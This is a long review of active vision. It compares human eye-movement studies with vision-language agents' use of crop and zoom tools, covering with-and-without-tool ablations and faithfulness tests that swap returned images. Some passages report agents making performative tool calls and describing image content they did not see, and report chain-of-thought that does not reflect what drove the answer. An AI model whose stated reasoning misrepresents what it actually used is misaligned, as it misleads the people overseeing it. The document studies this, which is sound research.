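Searching for one target is an unusually easy case, because a single location contains the whole answer. Yang, Lengyel and Wolpert (2016) used a task in which no single location was enough in *Active sensing in the categorization of visual patterns*. Three participants had to say whether a pattern hidden behind a black mask was patchy or stripy. Each fixation opened a small hole in the mask where the participant was looking.

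Yang and colleagues scored every possible fixation by its expected information gain, which they calculated in a convenient form:

Score(x) = H(z | x, D) − average over c of H(z | x, c, D)

D stands for everything revealed so far, z for the colour at x, and c for the category. This equals the earlier formula because mutual information is symmetric. On average, learning the colour reduces uncertainty about the category by as much as learning the category reduces uncertainty about the colour. The first term is large wherever the colour is hard to predict. The second subtracts the uncertainty about the colour that would remain even if the category were known.

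In the street photograph, the leaves of a tree would have a large first term because nobody can predict their exact pixels. Knowing the plate number wouldn't make those pixels any easier to predict, so a look at the leaves scores about zero. A look at the plate scores high because knowing the number would make its pixels much easier to predict.

The full score matched the participants' choices much better than its first term alone. Maps of where to look based on the first term alone were negatively correlated with where the participants looked. Looking at random would have taken 2.9 times as many holes to learn as much as the participants did. The participants also did 1.8 to 1.9 times as well as three simulated strategies that copied their general habits but ignored the details of what each hole had shown.

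An algorithm that always chose the highest score was 2.5 times as efficient as the participants. When Yang and colleagues gave it the participants' noisy vision, mistaken expectations and inaccurate saccades, it was only 1.45 times as efficient. They concluded that the participants' choice of where to look was about 70% efficient (1 / 1.45) and that much of the remaining loss came from seeing and aiming. It is also useful to separate choice from aim when evaluating a zooming agent, because the agent can choose the right target and still write the wrong coordinates.

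People may get such results without estimating the total gain from each look. In *An Information Maximization Model of Eye Movements*, Renninger, Coughlan and colleagues had observers study an unfamiliar silhouette for 1.2 seconds and then pick it out from two very similar ones. Their model represents the outline as many short edges, each with one of eight orientations. It blurs these orientations over a region that grows with distance from the point of gaze, from 0.08 degrees at the fovea to about 1.1 degrees at a distance of 10 degrees. The model then selects the next point of gaze that would leave the least entropy.

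The model did better than chance at predicting which places three observers looked at, and for two of them it did slightly better than a model based on visual contrast. Neither model could predict the order in which they looked at them. *Where to look next?* (2007), a later study of shape learning from the same institute, examined the order closely and suggests a simpler rule, in which people look where they are least sure of the shape, without working out which look would reduce their total uncertainty most.

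### Where people fall short

Simple rules for choosing where to look work only in some situations. Morvan and Maloney (2012), in *Human Visual Search Does Not Maximize the Post-Saccadic Probability of Identifying Targets*, designed a task in which the best place to look changes abruptly. Observers saw three squares in a row and made one saccade to whichever square they chose. A small dot then appeared near the top or bottom of the left or right square, never the middle one, and the observer earned money for saying which.

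Let ψ(e) be the chance of answering correctly when the dot is at distance e from the gaze, and let s be the distance between neighbouring squares. The chances of a correct answer are

- ψ(s) for a look at the middle square, and
- ½ψ(0) + ½ψ(2s) for a look at either side square.

Suppose ψ(0) is 1. If the squares are close together, with ψ(s) = 0.95 and ψ(2s) = 0.70, looking at the middle gives 95% accuracy and looking at a side gives 85%. If they are far apart, with ψ(s) = 0.60 and ψ(2s) = 0.50, the middle gives 60% and a side gives 75%. Observers should therefore switch from the middle to a side once the squares are far enough apart. Morvan and Maloney calculated this switching distance for each person from measurements of their vision.

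None of the five people tested changed strategy when the spacing changed or, in a second experiment, when the size of the squares changed. Their choices reduced their expected winnings by 9% on average. When the researchers told them where to look, they earned as much as the calculation predicted, so their eyesight was good enough and the problem was their choice of where to look. They had little chance to learn, since the spacings came in random order and nobody told them whether their answers were right.

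*Human visual search behaviour is far from ideal* (Nowakowska, Clarke and Hunt, 2017) describes the closest human counterpart to a redundant crop. Fourteen people looked for a line tilted 45 degrees to the right among many other lines. On one half of the screen, the other lines had orientations similar to one another, so a target there stood out without an eye movement. On the other half, the orientations varied widely, and people had to look directly at the lines to find the target. Every fixation should therefore have gone to this harder half.

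One participant searched almost entirely in this way, and two others came close. Most of the group made a large share of their fixations on the easy half, and each of these added about 360 milliseconds on trials without a target. Nowakowska and colleagues describe the benefit of these fixations as a perceived but not actual gain in certainty, which may be slightly too strong. In their pilot test, people who kept their eyes on the centre were right about easy displays 96% of the time when a target was present and 89% when it was absent, so a second look could sometimes help.

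A second experiment separated two failings. People checked too much, making seven eye movements on average before answering even when the display was easy throughout and contained no target. They also seemed to divide their looks poorly between the halves of half-easy, half-hard displays, which took 21% longer than the average of all-easy and all-hard displays would predict.

Whether people search inefficiently also depends on the material. In *Search strategies vary between different types of stimuli*, Nowakowska, Clarke and colleagues (2019) replaced the lines with desktop icons, using identical folders on the easy side, and everyone searched efficiently. People also differ widely from one another. *Does precrastination explain why some observers are suboptimal* describes some who come close to the best strategy, some who look at random, and others who favour the wrong side.

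A further weakness appears when people search for an unknown number of targets. In *Efficient Saccade Planning Requires Time and Clear Choices*, Ghahghaei and Verghese (2015) showed six patches for 0.9 seconds, any number of which could be targets. Some patches were easy to identify from the centre and others were not. In simulations, they compared a rule of looking where a target was most likely with a rule of looking where uncertainty was greatest.

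When each patch had a 17% chance of being a target, the two rules did almost equally well with two or three looks. When the chance was 83%, looking at the places most likely to hold a target did worse than looking at random, because it used looks on targets the searcher had already identified. Looking at the most likely places is nearly ideal in a search for one hidden patch.

Most of the five observers (two of whom were the authors) looked at likely and uncertain patches equally often. Ghahghaei and Verghese then removed all noise from the easy patches and made the observers wait 0.2 seconds before moving their eyes. Some chose uncertain patches more often, while others still tried to visit as many patches as possible. Across the experiments, better choices were associated with slower first saccades.

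People also seem to take little account of gaps in their own vision. Each eye has a blind spot, which the brain fills in from the surroundings. In *Eye movements do not preferentially test inferences in the blind spot*, Baykan and Schütz (2025) found that people searching with one eye didn't look there first, even though a look there should be especially informative. They learned to do so only when the targets they couldn't see always fell in the blind spot on the same side.

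### Acts that bring in no new information

Some actions help a person think even though they reveal nothing that was hidden. In the video game Tetris, a player turns and shifts falling shapes to fit them together. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, argued that players make some of these moves to simplify the problem rather than to carry out a plan. Turning a shape on the screen can be quicker and more reliable than imagining it turned. Kirsh and Maglio called such moves epistemic actions, and called moves that bring the player physically closer to the goal pragmatic actions. Researchers disagree about whether players make more or fewer epistemic actions as they improve.

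Turning the shape gives the player no new information, since the whole shape was already in view. It makes existing information easier to use, as does enlarging a crop from an image that has already been reduced. The benefit still depends on what appears on the screen, and would vanish if the game showed a random shape after each turn. A tool call that worked this way would therefore count as used.

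People remembering something also tend to look at the place where they originally saw it, even if nothing is there any more. Bhanap, Oberauer and Rosner (2026) describe this tendency, known as "looking at nothing", in *The role of eye movements and covert shifts of attention*. *Eye Movements Provide an Index of Veridical Memory for Temporal Order* describes an experiment by Johansson and Johansson in which people answered questions about the relative positions of objects they remembered. They took longer when they had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen. *The function of "looking-at-nothing" for sequential sensorimotor tasks* cites further evidence that recall suffers when people have to look somewhere other than the original place.

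When people are free to look where they like, the benefit is harder to find. *Less imageable words lead to more looks to blank locations* reports no evidence that such looks helped memory, and attributes the discrepancy to method, since the studies that found a benefit told people where to look. If, as the title suggests, people look at blank places more often when a word is hard to picture, those looks will be more common on difficult questions and may seem useless even if they help. The same may be true of an agent's zooms.

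Looking at an empty screen is like making a tool call that returns nothing informative, so when the look helps, it corresponds to a call that was needed even though its result was not used. The mechanism may differ between people and agents. In people, shifting attention without moving the eyes may also help, according to earlier work that Bhanap and colleagues cite.

### From the eye to the crop tool

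The expected benefit of a crop can be calculated in the same way as that of a look. Even before cropping, we know that a call can't be expected to remove more bits of uncertainty than the model's current entropy, or to raise accuracy by more than its current chance of error. A model that is 97% sure of a shovel's colour can expect to gain at most 3 percentage points of accuracy from looking.

That ceiling is only as accurate as the model's confidence. In the example of the shopping cart and the dog, the model gave the right answer a score of 0.29. If the scores are treated as probabilities of the two possible answers, the wrong one had a probability of 71%, and the expected gain from a look was at most 29 points. The crop raised the right answer's score by 56 points. Gemini's frequent confident errors about details lost in shrinking would be a bigger problem, because they would make a zoom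 seem nearly useless where it is needed, and the model, like the people in the blind-spot experiment, would not look there.

An ideal searcher is much harder to build for street photographs than for striped patches. Najemnik and Geisler knew the statistics of their images because they had made them, and they had measured how well each observer could see the target at every distance from the point of gaze. Vohra and Xu measured something similar for models by finding the smallest letters they could read, but only for clean text on plain backgrounds. Nobody knows the exact probability of everything a crop from an ordinary photograph might contain, so any calculation of expected gain has to rely on estimates.

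A person with open eyes is always looking somewhere, so they mainly choose where to look. An agent can also choose to answer at once, and an unnecessary call usually takes far longer than a third of a second. Both can have reasons to plan several looks ahead. Hoppe and Rothkopf (2019) point out in *Multi-step planning of eye movements in visual search* that when a task takes several actions, the whole sequence may determine the reward. An agent might first enlarge one side of the street to find the white vans before zooming in on a plate. The first crop could be the right way to begin even if it leaves the answer as uncertain as before.

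Looking again at the same spot helps an agent less than it helps a person. Human vision is noisy, so a second fixation gives a slightly different sample and can correct the first. A crop tool that receives the same coordinates twice returns the same pixels. The earlier crop is also normally still in the model's input, whereas a person keeps little detail from one fixation to the next. An identical second crop therefore adds no information in Shannon's sense, and any benefit must come from the extra processing or the extra text.

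The largest difference between a saccade and a tool call is that an agent has to write a request to make the call. That request stays in the agent's input and can affect the answer by itself, whereas a glance produces no text.

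## Do agents answer better with the tool than without it?

The simplest way to test whether the crop tool helps is to run the same model on the same questions with and without it, then compare the scores. This requires no access to the model's internal probabilities, so it works on commercial models too. But it compares whole runs, whereas the definition of a needed call compares two continuations from the same point in a trace. So it can show that having the tool helps on a set of questions, but not that any particular call helped.

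### Six open models

Wang and colleagues tested six open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters each, with and without the tool. To switch the tool off, they replaced each model's usual instructions with a short request to reason step by step and disabled the software that runs tool calls. They kept the models' weights and sampling settings the same. The test sets were V*, both versions of HR-Bench, VisualProbe, and MME-RealWorld-Lite, which has 1,919 multiple-choice questions about high-resolution images. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained from the tool.

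| Model | Calls per question on V* | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | VisualProbe | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 0.9 | +3.6 | −0.4 | +4.2 | +7.6 | +10.0 |
| Mini-o3 | 2.1 | +5.5 | +4.8 | +5.8 | +21.3 | +11.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.1 | +6.9 | +5.0 | +3.8 | +11.7 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 1.1 | +4.4 | 0.0 | −1.6 | +6.8 | −1.3 |
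| Thyme | 0.1 | +3.0 | +3.6 | +4.8 | +2.6 | +6.3 |

The average gain across the thirty results is about 4 points. DeepEyes made about one call per question on V* and gained nothing on any test set. Mini-o3 improved from 33.7% to 55.0% on VisualProbe, which has small targets and free-form answers. Both Qwen models also gained the most on VisualProbe.

The smaller differences are partly luck. V* has only 191 questions, so a gain of 5.5 points is about ten questions. Mini-o3's answers also vary randomly between runs. Four runs with the tool averaged 85.1%, but the table uses a run that scored 87.8%. Using the average would reduce its gain on V* from 5.5 points to 2.8. The gain of 21.3 points on VisualProbe is much too large to be explained by luck.

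### The choice of baseline

Thyme gained 3 points on V* while calling the tool only once for every ten questions. Guo and colleagues tested Thyme on the same photographs and found that the tool lowered its score by 1.1 points on V* and 1.5 on the 4K version of HR-Bench. Their result is evidence against the idea that a few very useful calls produced the gain.

Thyme's scores with its tool are similar in the two studies (83.2% and 82.7% on V*, 78.3% and 77.0% on HR-Bench 4K), but its scores without the tool differ. Wang and colleagues measured 80.2% on V* and 74.7% on HR-Bench 4K without the tool. Guo and colleagues, who used a prompt that forbade code and asked for reasoning in text only, measured 83.8% and 78.5%. The gap of almost 4 points, probably due to the difference between the two tool-free prompts, is as large as many of the gains in the table.

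Describing a tool in the prompt can also lower a model's score. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, gave two models the description of a crop tool but forbade them to call it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score over six test sets fell from 48.4% to 42.6%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's fell from 53.0% to 40.0%. On V* alone, Qwen3-VL-8B lost almost 26 points.

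Qwen2.5-VL did no better when it could use the tool (42.2%), so the description itself seems to have caused its loss. Qwen3-VL reached 61.2% with the tool. Its developers had trained it to crop images, so much of its loss may have come from being unable to crop.

The tool's apparent value depends on the baseline. Qwen3-VL scores 8.2 points higher with the tool than with a prompt that doesn't mention it, and 21.2 points higher than with a prompt that describes the tool but forbids its use. Ma and colleagues chose the first baseline because the second artificially handicaps the model, so removing that handicap would count as a benefit of the tool.

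### Rescued and broken answers

A small difference between two scores can hide many changed answers. Ma and colleagues divide the difference into four parts. Let F be the questions that the model gets wrong without the tool and S the questions that it gets right. The model then tries all of them again with the tool available, and either makes a call or doesn't. The gap between tool-available and tool-free accuracy is

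G = P(F) · P(call | F) · P(right | call, F)
 + P(F) · P(no call | F) · P(right | no call, F)
 − P(S) · P(call | S) · P(wrong | call, S)
 − P(S) · P(no call | S) · P(wrong | no call, S)

The first two lines cover questions that the model got wrong without the tool but right when it was available, with and without a call. The last two cover questions that went from right to wrong. The formula is exact because every question whose result changed falls into one of these four groups.

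Take 100 invented questions, of which a model gets 60 right without the tool:

| Without the tool | With the tool available | Questions | Changed answers | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Makes a call | 20 | 10 rescued | +10 |
| Wrong | Makes no call | 20 | 2 rescued | +2 |
| Right | Makes a call | 30 | 6 broken | −6 |
| Right | Makes no call | 30 | 3 broken | −3 |

The first row is 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.10 in the formula. The four rows add up to +3, so accuracy rises from 60% to 63%, although 21 answers switched between right and wrong. In 34 of the 50 questions with a call, the tool didn't change whether the model's answer was correct.

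Suppose further training reduces the broken answers from nine to one but doesn't help the agent use the tool to answer any more of the questions it otherwise gets wrong. The benefit of the tool would still rise from 3 points to 11.

Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in real training. They trained both Qwen models on about 15,000 examples with an outcome-only reward and tested them with and without the tool every 80 steps. Figures are percentages, except the gap, which is in percentage points.

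| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before → after | Qwen3-VL-8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 48 → 63 | 53 → 69 |
| Accuracy with the tool | 42 → 65 | 61 → 74 |
| Gap | −6 → +2 | +8 → +5 |
| Failures rescued when the model made a call | 10 → 13 | 41 → 37 |
| Successes broken when the model made a call | 40 → 4 | 16 → 7 |

Before training, when Qwen2.5-VL called the tool on a question it could answer without it, it got the answer wrong 40% of the time. Training nearly eliminated these errors. The rescue rate, which is the share of questions failed without the tool that a model answered correctly with it, hardly changed in either model. That comparison is a little unfair to the trained models, because the questions they still failed without the tool were harder than before. The rescue rate did rise substantially on the questions each model had failed at the start, but it improved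 little on those the model continued to fail without the tool.

The change in accuracy with the tool equals the change without it plus the change in the gap. For Qwen2.5-VL that is 15 + 8 = 23 points, and for Qwen3-VL it is 16 − 3 = 13. To cover the whole of training, Ma and colleagues added up the size of both changes over all the checkpoints, ignoring whether they were positive or negative, and calculated

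share due to the tool = |change in gap| / (|change without tool| + |change in gap|)

The result was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL (uncertainty range 0.20 to 0.41) and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL (0.10 to 0.31). The formula counts a shrinking advantage from having the tool in the same way as a growing one. Qwen3-VL's advantage shrank during training, so 0.22 is not the share of its improvement that came from the tool.

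Ma and colleagues also trained both models without the tool. When tested without it, these models scored 64.4% and 67.8%, while the models trained with the tool scored 63.6% and 68.1%. So the improvement in tool-free accuracy didn't depend on training with the tool.

### Why some failures remain

On V*, HR-Bench 4K and the hardest part of VisualProbe, Qwen2.5-VL got 370 questions wrong both before and after training, with or without the tool. It made at least one tool call on 99 of these questions and none on the other 271. Two of the researchers examined all 99 failures with calls and a random 100 of those without.

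| What went wrong | Number in the sample | Estimated share of all 370 |
|---|---|---|
| No call, though the model should have made one | 82 of 100 | 60% |
| No call, and not clearly a missed opportunity | 18 of 100 | 13% |
| The crop showed the wrong place | 52 of 99 | 14% |
| The crop was right but the answer was wrong | 37 of 99 | 10% |
| The crop was right but the detail was still too hard to see | 10 of 99 | 3% |

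The last column scales the sampled results up to all the failures. By far the most common problem was a call that the model never made. However, counting a call as missing depends on a judgement about what a sensible person would have done. Nobody forced the model to zoom when answering those questions, and it often failed when it did zoom, which suggests that many of the missing calls would have failed too.

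An agent that makes many unnecessary calls can therefore also miss necessary ones. A developer who penalizes every call might make the agent miss more necessary ones.

### Which questions benefit

Guo and colleagues counted rescued and broken answers in two 7-billion-parameter agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2 (a successor to DeepEyes). Both write and run Python code, mainly to process images and do calculations. The 15 test sets included photographs, scanned text, charts and mathematics. The table covers only questions on which the agent used its tool, and compares its answers with those it gave when told not to write code.

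| | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong both times | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Rescued | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Broken | 9.4% | 4.0% |

The tool corrects about as many answers as it spoils, but the balance varies by subject. Code raised DeepEyesV2's score on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, from 83.3% to 88.1%, but lowered it from 43.1% to 37.8% on the mathematics set WeMath. DeepEyesV2 also generated more text with the tool, averaging 445 tokens per question compared with 413 without it.

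They also looked for questions that an agent could solve only with its tool. As a second comparison, they trained a text-only model on examples from the same source as DeepEyesV2's, with the tool calls removed. Of the questions that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, either this model or DeepEyesV2 without tools could also solve 93.2%. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

These percentages probably make the tools look less useful than they were, because the tool-free side had two chances at each question and many questions were multiple choice. But some of the remaining 6.8% and 4.0% will be lucky answers by the agents with tools, and a single run per condition can't distinguish those from answers the tools helped produce.

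Repeating each question helps. Zhao, Wang and Yang (2026), in *R²*, ran every question five times with a crop tool and five times without, and sorted the questions by these rules:

| Category | Correct with the tool | Correct without it | Runs that made a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-independent | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | any number |
| Tool-beneficial | 4 or 5 | 0 to 2 | 3 or more |
| Challenging | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | any number |
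| Tool-harmful | 0 to 2 | 4 or 5 | 3 or more |
| Ambiguous | all other questions | | |

With Qwen3-VL-8B, tool-beneficial questions made up at most 12.44% of any of the seven test sets. The highest share was in ZoomBench, whose questions are about small regions of an image. More than 60% of the questions in V* and both versions of HR-Bench were tool-independent. The maximum tool-beneficial share rose to 15.40% when Zhao and colleagues used Mini-o3 for the runs with the tool but kept Qwen3-VL for the runs without it, so that result partly reflects differences between the two models.

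The rules pick out only clear cases. A question that goes from three correct answers to five counts as ambiguous, even though the tool may have helped. With Qwen3-VL on V*, no question met the standard for tool-beneficial, yet the tool raised the model's score from 74.9% to 84.3%, so the gain must have come from questions in other categories. 12.44% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a tool can help at all.

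With only five runs, a question can also be misclassified by chance. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, with or without the tool. It has a 19% chance of getting at least four out of five runs right with the tool, and a 50% chance of getting at most two right without it. If the model usually calls the tool, the question has a 0.19 × 0.50 ≈ 9% chance of counting as tool-beneficial, and the same chance of counting as tool-harmful.

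The tool raised Qwen3-VL's average accuracy across the seven test sets by 6.2 points, but that average combines large gains and large losses. Accuracy rose from 12% to 83% on tool-beneficial questions and fell from 89% to 36% on tool-harmful ones. Part of this contrast is expected, because Zhao and colleagues had used the same model to sort the questions into these categories.

Qwen3-VL zoomed in about once per question (0.97 calls) even on tool-independent questions, where it had no need to, and 1.34 times on tool-beneficial ones. It made the most calls, 2.24 per question, where the tool did harm. Repeated zooming may cause errors, or the model may zoom repeatedly when it is already confused.

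### Larger models

Commercial models can gain far more from a zoom tool than these small open models. An Anthropic developer guide shows how to build a tool that crops regions from the full-resolution original and returns them enlarged. According to the guide, the tool "more than doubles accuracy" on a public chart-reading test. 0dev's *Zoom Tool Dramatically Boosts Vision Model Accuracy on Chartography Benchmark* identifies the test as Chartography, a set of 100 questions about dense professional charts, and reports that Claude Fable 5 rose from 29% to 73% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 13% to 44%.

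The benefit is smaller on CharXiv, which tests reasoning about charts from scientific papers. jc-aiwiki's *claude fable 5 mythos 5* lists Fable 5 at 88.9% without tools and 93.5% with them, and Claude Opus 4.8 at 80.5% and 89.9%. These tools may include more than zooming. Fable 5 had less room to improve on CharXiv, but the tools also removed a smaller share of its errors, about 41% compared with 62% on Chartography.

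Model size probably doesn't fully explain the large gains. The charts in Chartography have tiny details that can become illegible when the charts are shrunk. Mini-o3, with only 7 billion parameters, also gained most on a test with small targets. The VisualNeedle results for Gemini 3.1 Pro fit this pattern.

Real tasks often need several tools, which makes it harder to tell what each one contributes. For *AGENTVISTA*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 209 tasks based on everyday photographs, screenshots and diagrams, such as matching a floor in a photograph to a product and calculating the cost of covering a room with it. They gave two models from late 2025 different sets of tools.

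| Available tools | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 13.4% |
| Image processing only | 20.1% | 17.2% |
| Search only | 26.3% | 13.4% |
| All tools | 27.3% | 17.7% |

Gemini benefited mainly from search and Claude mainly from image processing. A tool's value also depends on which other tools are available. Gemini solved four more tasks with image processing alone than with no tools, but only two more with the full set of tools than with search alone. Claude solved eight more and nine more in the same two comparisons. The full set also let the models run calculations, so cropping images may not explain any of the gains over search alone.

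With 209 tasks, a difference of two or four tasks could easily be chance. The task selection also favoured tools. Su and colleagues removed every task that an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had solved without tools, and kept only tasks on which another Gemini model used at least two kinds of tool. Scores without tools would probably have been higher on an unfiltered set.

### What else changes with the tool

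Switching on a crop tool adds a description to the prompt, lets the model write a request, gives it another turn to think, and returns an image. The difference in accuracy combines the effects of all four. A large gain is hard to explain without the returned image when the question is about a detail that shrinking made illegible. But a gain of 3 or 4 points could come from the prompt alone, as the conflicting results for Thyme show.

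When a model fails without the tool but succeeds after calling it, the crop may not be the reason. At the end of training, Ma and colleagues collected 269 such rescues. Two doctoral students and Gemini 3 Pro examined the crops and the reasoning, and a rescue counted as genuine only if the human and AI judgements agreed that the crop had helped. For Qwen3-VL, 174 of 187 rescues passed (93%), but for Qwen2.5-VL only 52 of 82 did (63%). The other rescues may have come from the extra text or from a small prompt change that altered a close decision.

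Conversely, calls that don't improve accuracy aren't necessarily performative. An agent may read its crops carefully even when it could have answered without them. Guo and colleagues had a model judge whether each tool had supplied new and correct information that the agent then used. On the questions from runs that met this standard, DeepEyesV2 also solved 60% without tools, and Thyme solved 79%. If the judge was right, many of those calls were redundant rather than performative.

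DeepEyes's gain of zero therefore has several possible explanations. Its crops might have had no effect, confirmed answers it already had, or corrected as many answers as they made wrong. A researcher has to swap the returned images to find out whether their content affected the answers.

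## What happens when the returned image is replaced?

Researchers who swap an agent's crops are adapting a method first used on written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered a language model's step-by-step reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. In one test, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model then wrote the rest of its reasoning again from that point. One problem concerned an invented people, the Huhulians, 30% of whom own a television. Of those owners, 24% have at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2% of all Huhulians. With 24% changed to 20%, the original model calculated 6% and chose a wrong option, 4.67%.

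The reasoning clearly affected that answer, but its influence varied widely by subject. Removing all the reasoning changed more than 60% of the model's answers to algebra problems, but fewer than 10% of its answers to three sets of science questions.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, to check whether extra text helped only by giving the model more room to compute. The dots didn't raise accuracy. Later tool experiments made similar substitutions with blank images and placeholder texts. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) still uses a version of the dot test, but replaces the whole reasoning with just three dots because earlier work had found that long rows of repeated filler give less reliable results.

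### Wrong crops in finished traces

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied the method to two zooming agents, DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner. They damaged the images by randomly shifting and resizing each requested rectangle until it barely overlapped the original, then giving the model the crop from the new location. They damaged the text by having GPT-4o insert a mistake. They also tried random noise and a mask over the part of the crop that showed the target. The table gives the results on V*, counting only runs that made a tool call.

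| | DeepEyes | Pixel Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with nothing changed | 89.0% | 87.4% |
| Change with wrong crops | −1.05 points | −1.64 points |
| Change with noise | −0.52 | +0.55 |
| Change with the target masked | −0.52 | −1.09 |
| Change with a mistake in the text | −13.09 | −8.20 |

The wrong crops had very little effect. Liu and colleagues tested it with McNemar's test, which compares how many answers went from right to wrong with how many went the other way. The wrong crops made four of DeepEyes's 191 answers wrong and corrected two. For Pixel Reasoner, they made four of 183 answers wrong and corrected one. These are the only counts that fit the reported changes and their p-values. Differences this small could easily be chance. Damaging the text had a much larger effect, which is very unlikely to be chance.

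However, the text was damaged more severely than the image. GPT-4o had the right answer and instructions to make the text support a wrong option from the list. For the question about the glove's material, it might write that the glove looks like leather. A wrong crop only shows something else, such as a wall. The closest visual equivalent would be a picture of a leather glove, which might have changed many more answers.

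Many of the original crops also lacked the information needed to answer the question, so replacing them with other uninformative crops can't do much harm. Human annotators judged that the crops alone contained enough to answer the question in 56% of DeepEyes's traces on V* and 44% of Pixel Reasoner's.

### Leakage through later text

A more basic flaw in swapping images in a finished trace is that the agent's text can still contain what it read from the originals. Suppose an agent zooms in on the white van, writes down the plate number, and zooms in again to check it. A researcher then replaces both crops with pictures of a shop window but leaves the agent's text unchanged. The model can copy the number from that text into its answer without seeing the plate.

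Liu and colleagues held the text fixed while they swapped the crops, so an unchanged answer could mean either that the model ignored the crop or that it had read the real crop earlier and written down what it saw. Lanham and colleagues avoided this problem in their test with mistakes, because the model had to rewrite everything after the altered sentence.

Wang and colleagues considered replaying old traces and rejected the idea for this reason. They also considered keeping only the coordinates of the old calls. That would stop the leak, but it would also prevent the agent from reacting to the substitutes, for instance by trying a different rectangle. They chose to replace the images while the agent was working:

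1. The agent receives the photograph and the question and writes its first call as usual.
2. The software discards the real crop and returns one of the same shape from a random place in the photograph.
3. The agent continues with only the substitute in its input, and may answer or make another call.
4. The software replaces every later return as well. If the agent reaches the limit of 12 calls without answering, the question counts as wrong.

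The new run includes no text from an earlier run, so nothing the agent writes can describe a real crop. The table shows the results for the same six models on V*.

| Model | Accuracy, real crops | Accuracy, random crops | Calls per question, real → random | Runs that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.8% | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0% |
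| Thyme | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 23.6% | 2.1 → 9.1 | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 30.4% | 1.1 → 6.5 | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4% | 38.2% | 1.1 → 6.5 | 50.3% |

DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner changed about as little as they did in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so leakage probably explains little of that earlier result. It could still be serious for agents that make several calls and write notes between them, such as Mini-o3.

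### Models that did not change

DeepEyes's accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of its normal level on all five test sets. Replacing the image could still have corrected some answers and spoiled a similar number of others, but this is unlikely on V*, where Liu and colleagues counted only six answers that switched between right and wrong.

DeepEyes's descriptions of its crops also suggest that it doesn't use them. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the first crop in each run on V* with either a crop centred on the target or a random crop without it. They then checked whether the agent's next text correctly described the target as present or absent. DeepEyes described the target as present in 98.8% of the crops that didn't contain it.

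CodeV, whose developers had rewarded it for zooming in on the right region, made the opposite error. It rarely reported seeing a target that was missing from the crop, but it reported the target as absent in 87.9% of the crops that did show it. A test that used only crops without the target would have missed this error and made CodeV appear to read its crops carefully.

Pixel Reasoner reported 57% of the missing targets as present, so it noticed that the other 43% were absent. Yet wrong crops lowered its V* accuracy by only about 2 points. An agent can apparently read a crop, recognise that it shows the wrong thing, and still answer correctly from the full photograph. An unchanged answer shows that the crop didn't affect the answer, but the agent may still have read the crop.

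The result also depends on which questions are tested. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, random crops lowered Pixel Reasoner's accuracy from 64.4% to 49.3%, below the 54.4% it scored without the tool. A researcher who tested it only on V* would have wrongly concluded that its crops never matter.

Thyme's result on V* is almost no evidence of whether it uses its crops. It made about 19 calls on 191 questions, or 0.1 per question, so at least nine questions in ten had no image to replace. Even if each call was on a different question and all 19 answers depended entirely on the crop, Thyme's total score would fall by only about 6 points. Random guessing, which scores 36% on V*, would still get about seven of the 19 right. To find out whether Thyme uses its crops, a researcher would have to limit the analysis to runs in which it made a call.

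### Retry loops

The collapse of the other three models shows that they react to what the tool returns. When Mini-o3 received an irrelevant crop instead of the glove, it wrote that it seemed to have missed the glove and would try another rectangle. That was sensible, but every new rectangle produced another irrelevant crop, and most of its runs ended at the limit without an answer.

A large fall in accuracy can therefore greatly overstate the value of the real crops. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 60.7 points on V* when it received random crops, but the tool had raised its score by only 6.9 points. Most of the loss came from runs in which the model might well have answered correctly if it had stopped trying to zoom.

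Wang and colleagues measured this part of the loss by repeating the experiment with one change. When an agent reached the limit, they told it that no more calls were allowed and that it had to answer immediately.

| Condition on V* | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real crops | 87.8% | 91.1% | 86.4% |
| No tool | 82.3% | 84.2% | 82.0% |
| Random crops, forced to answer at the limit | 36.6% | 73.0% | 69.6% |
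| Random crops, no forced answer | 23.6% | 30.4% | 38.2% |

Forcing an answer recovered about 70% of Qwen3-VL-8B's loss and 65% of Qwen3-VL-4B's, but only 20% of Mini-o3's. With a forced answer, Mini-o3 did about as well as random guessing.

All three models still scored lower than they did without the tool. If the only effect of random crops were to remove the real ones, the models should have relied on the full photograph and scored about 82% to 84%. The wrong crops seem to have misled them as well. An agent that trusts its tool has reason to think it misjudged where the glove was, and a dozen irrelevant pictures may distract it from a correct first impression.

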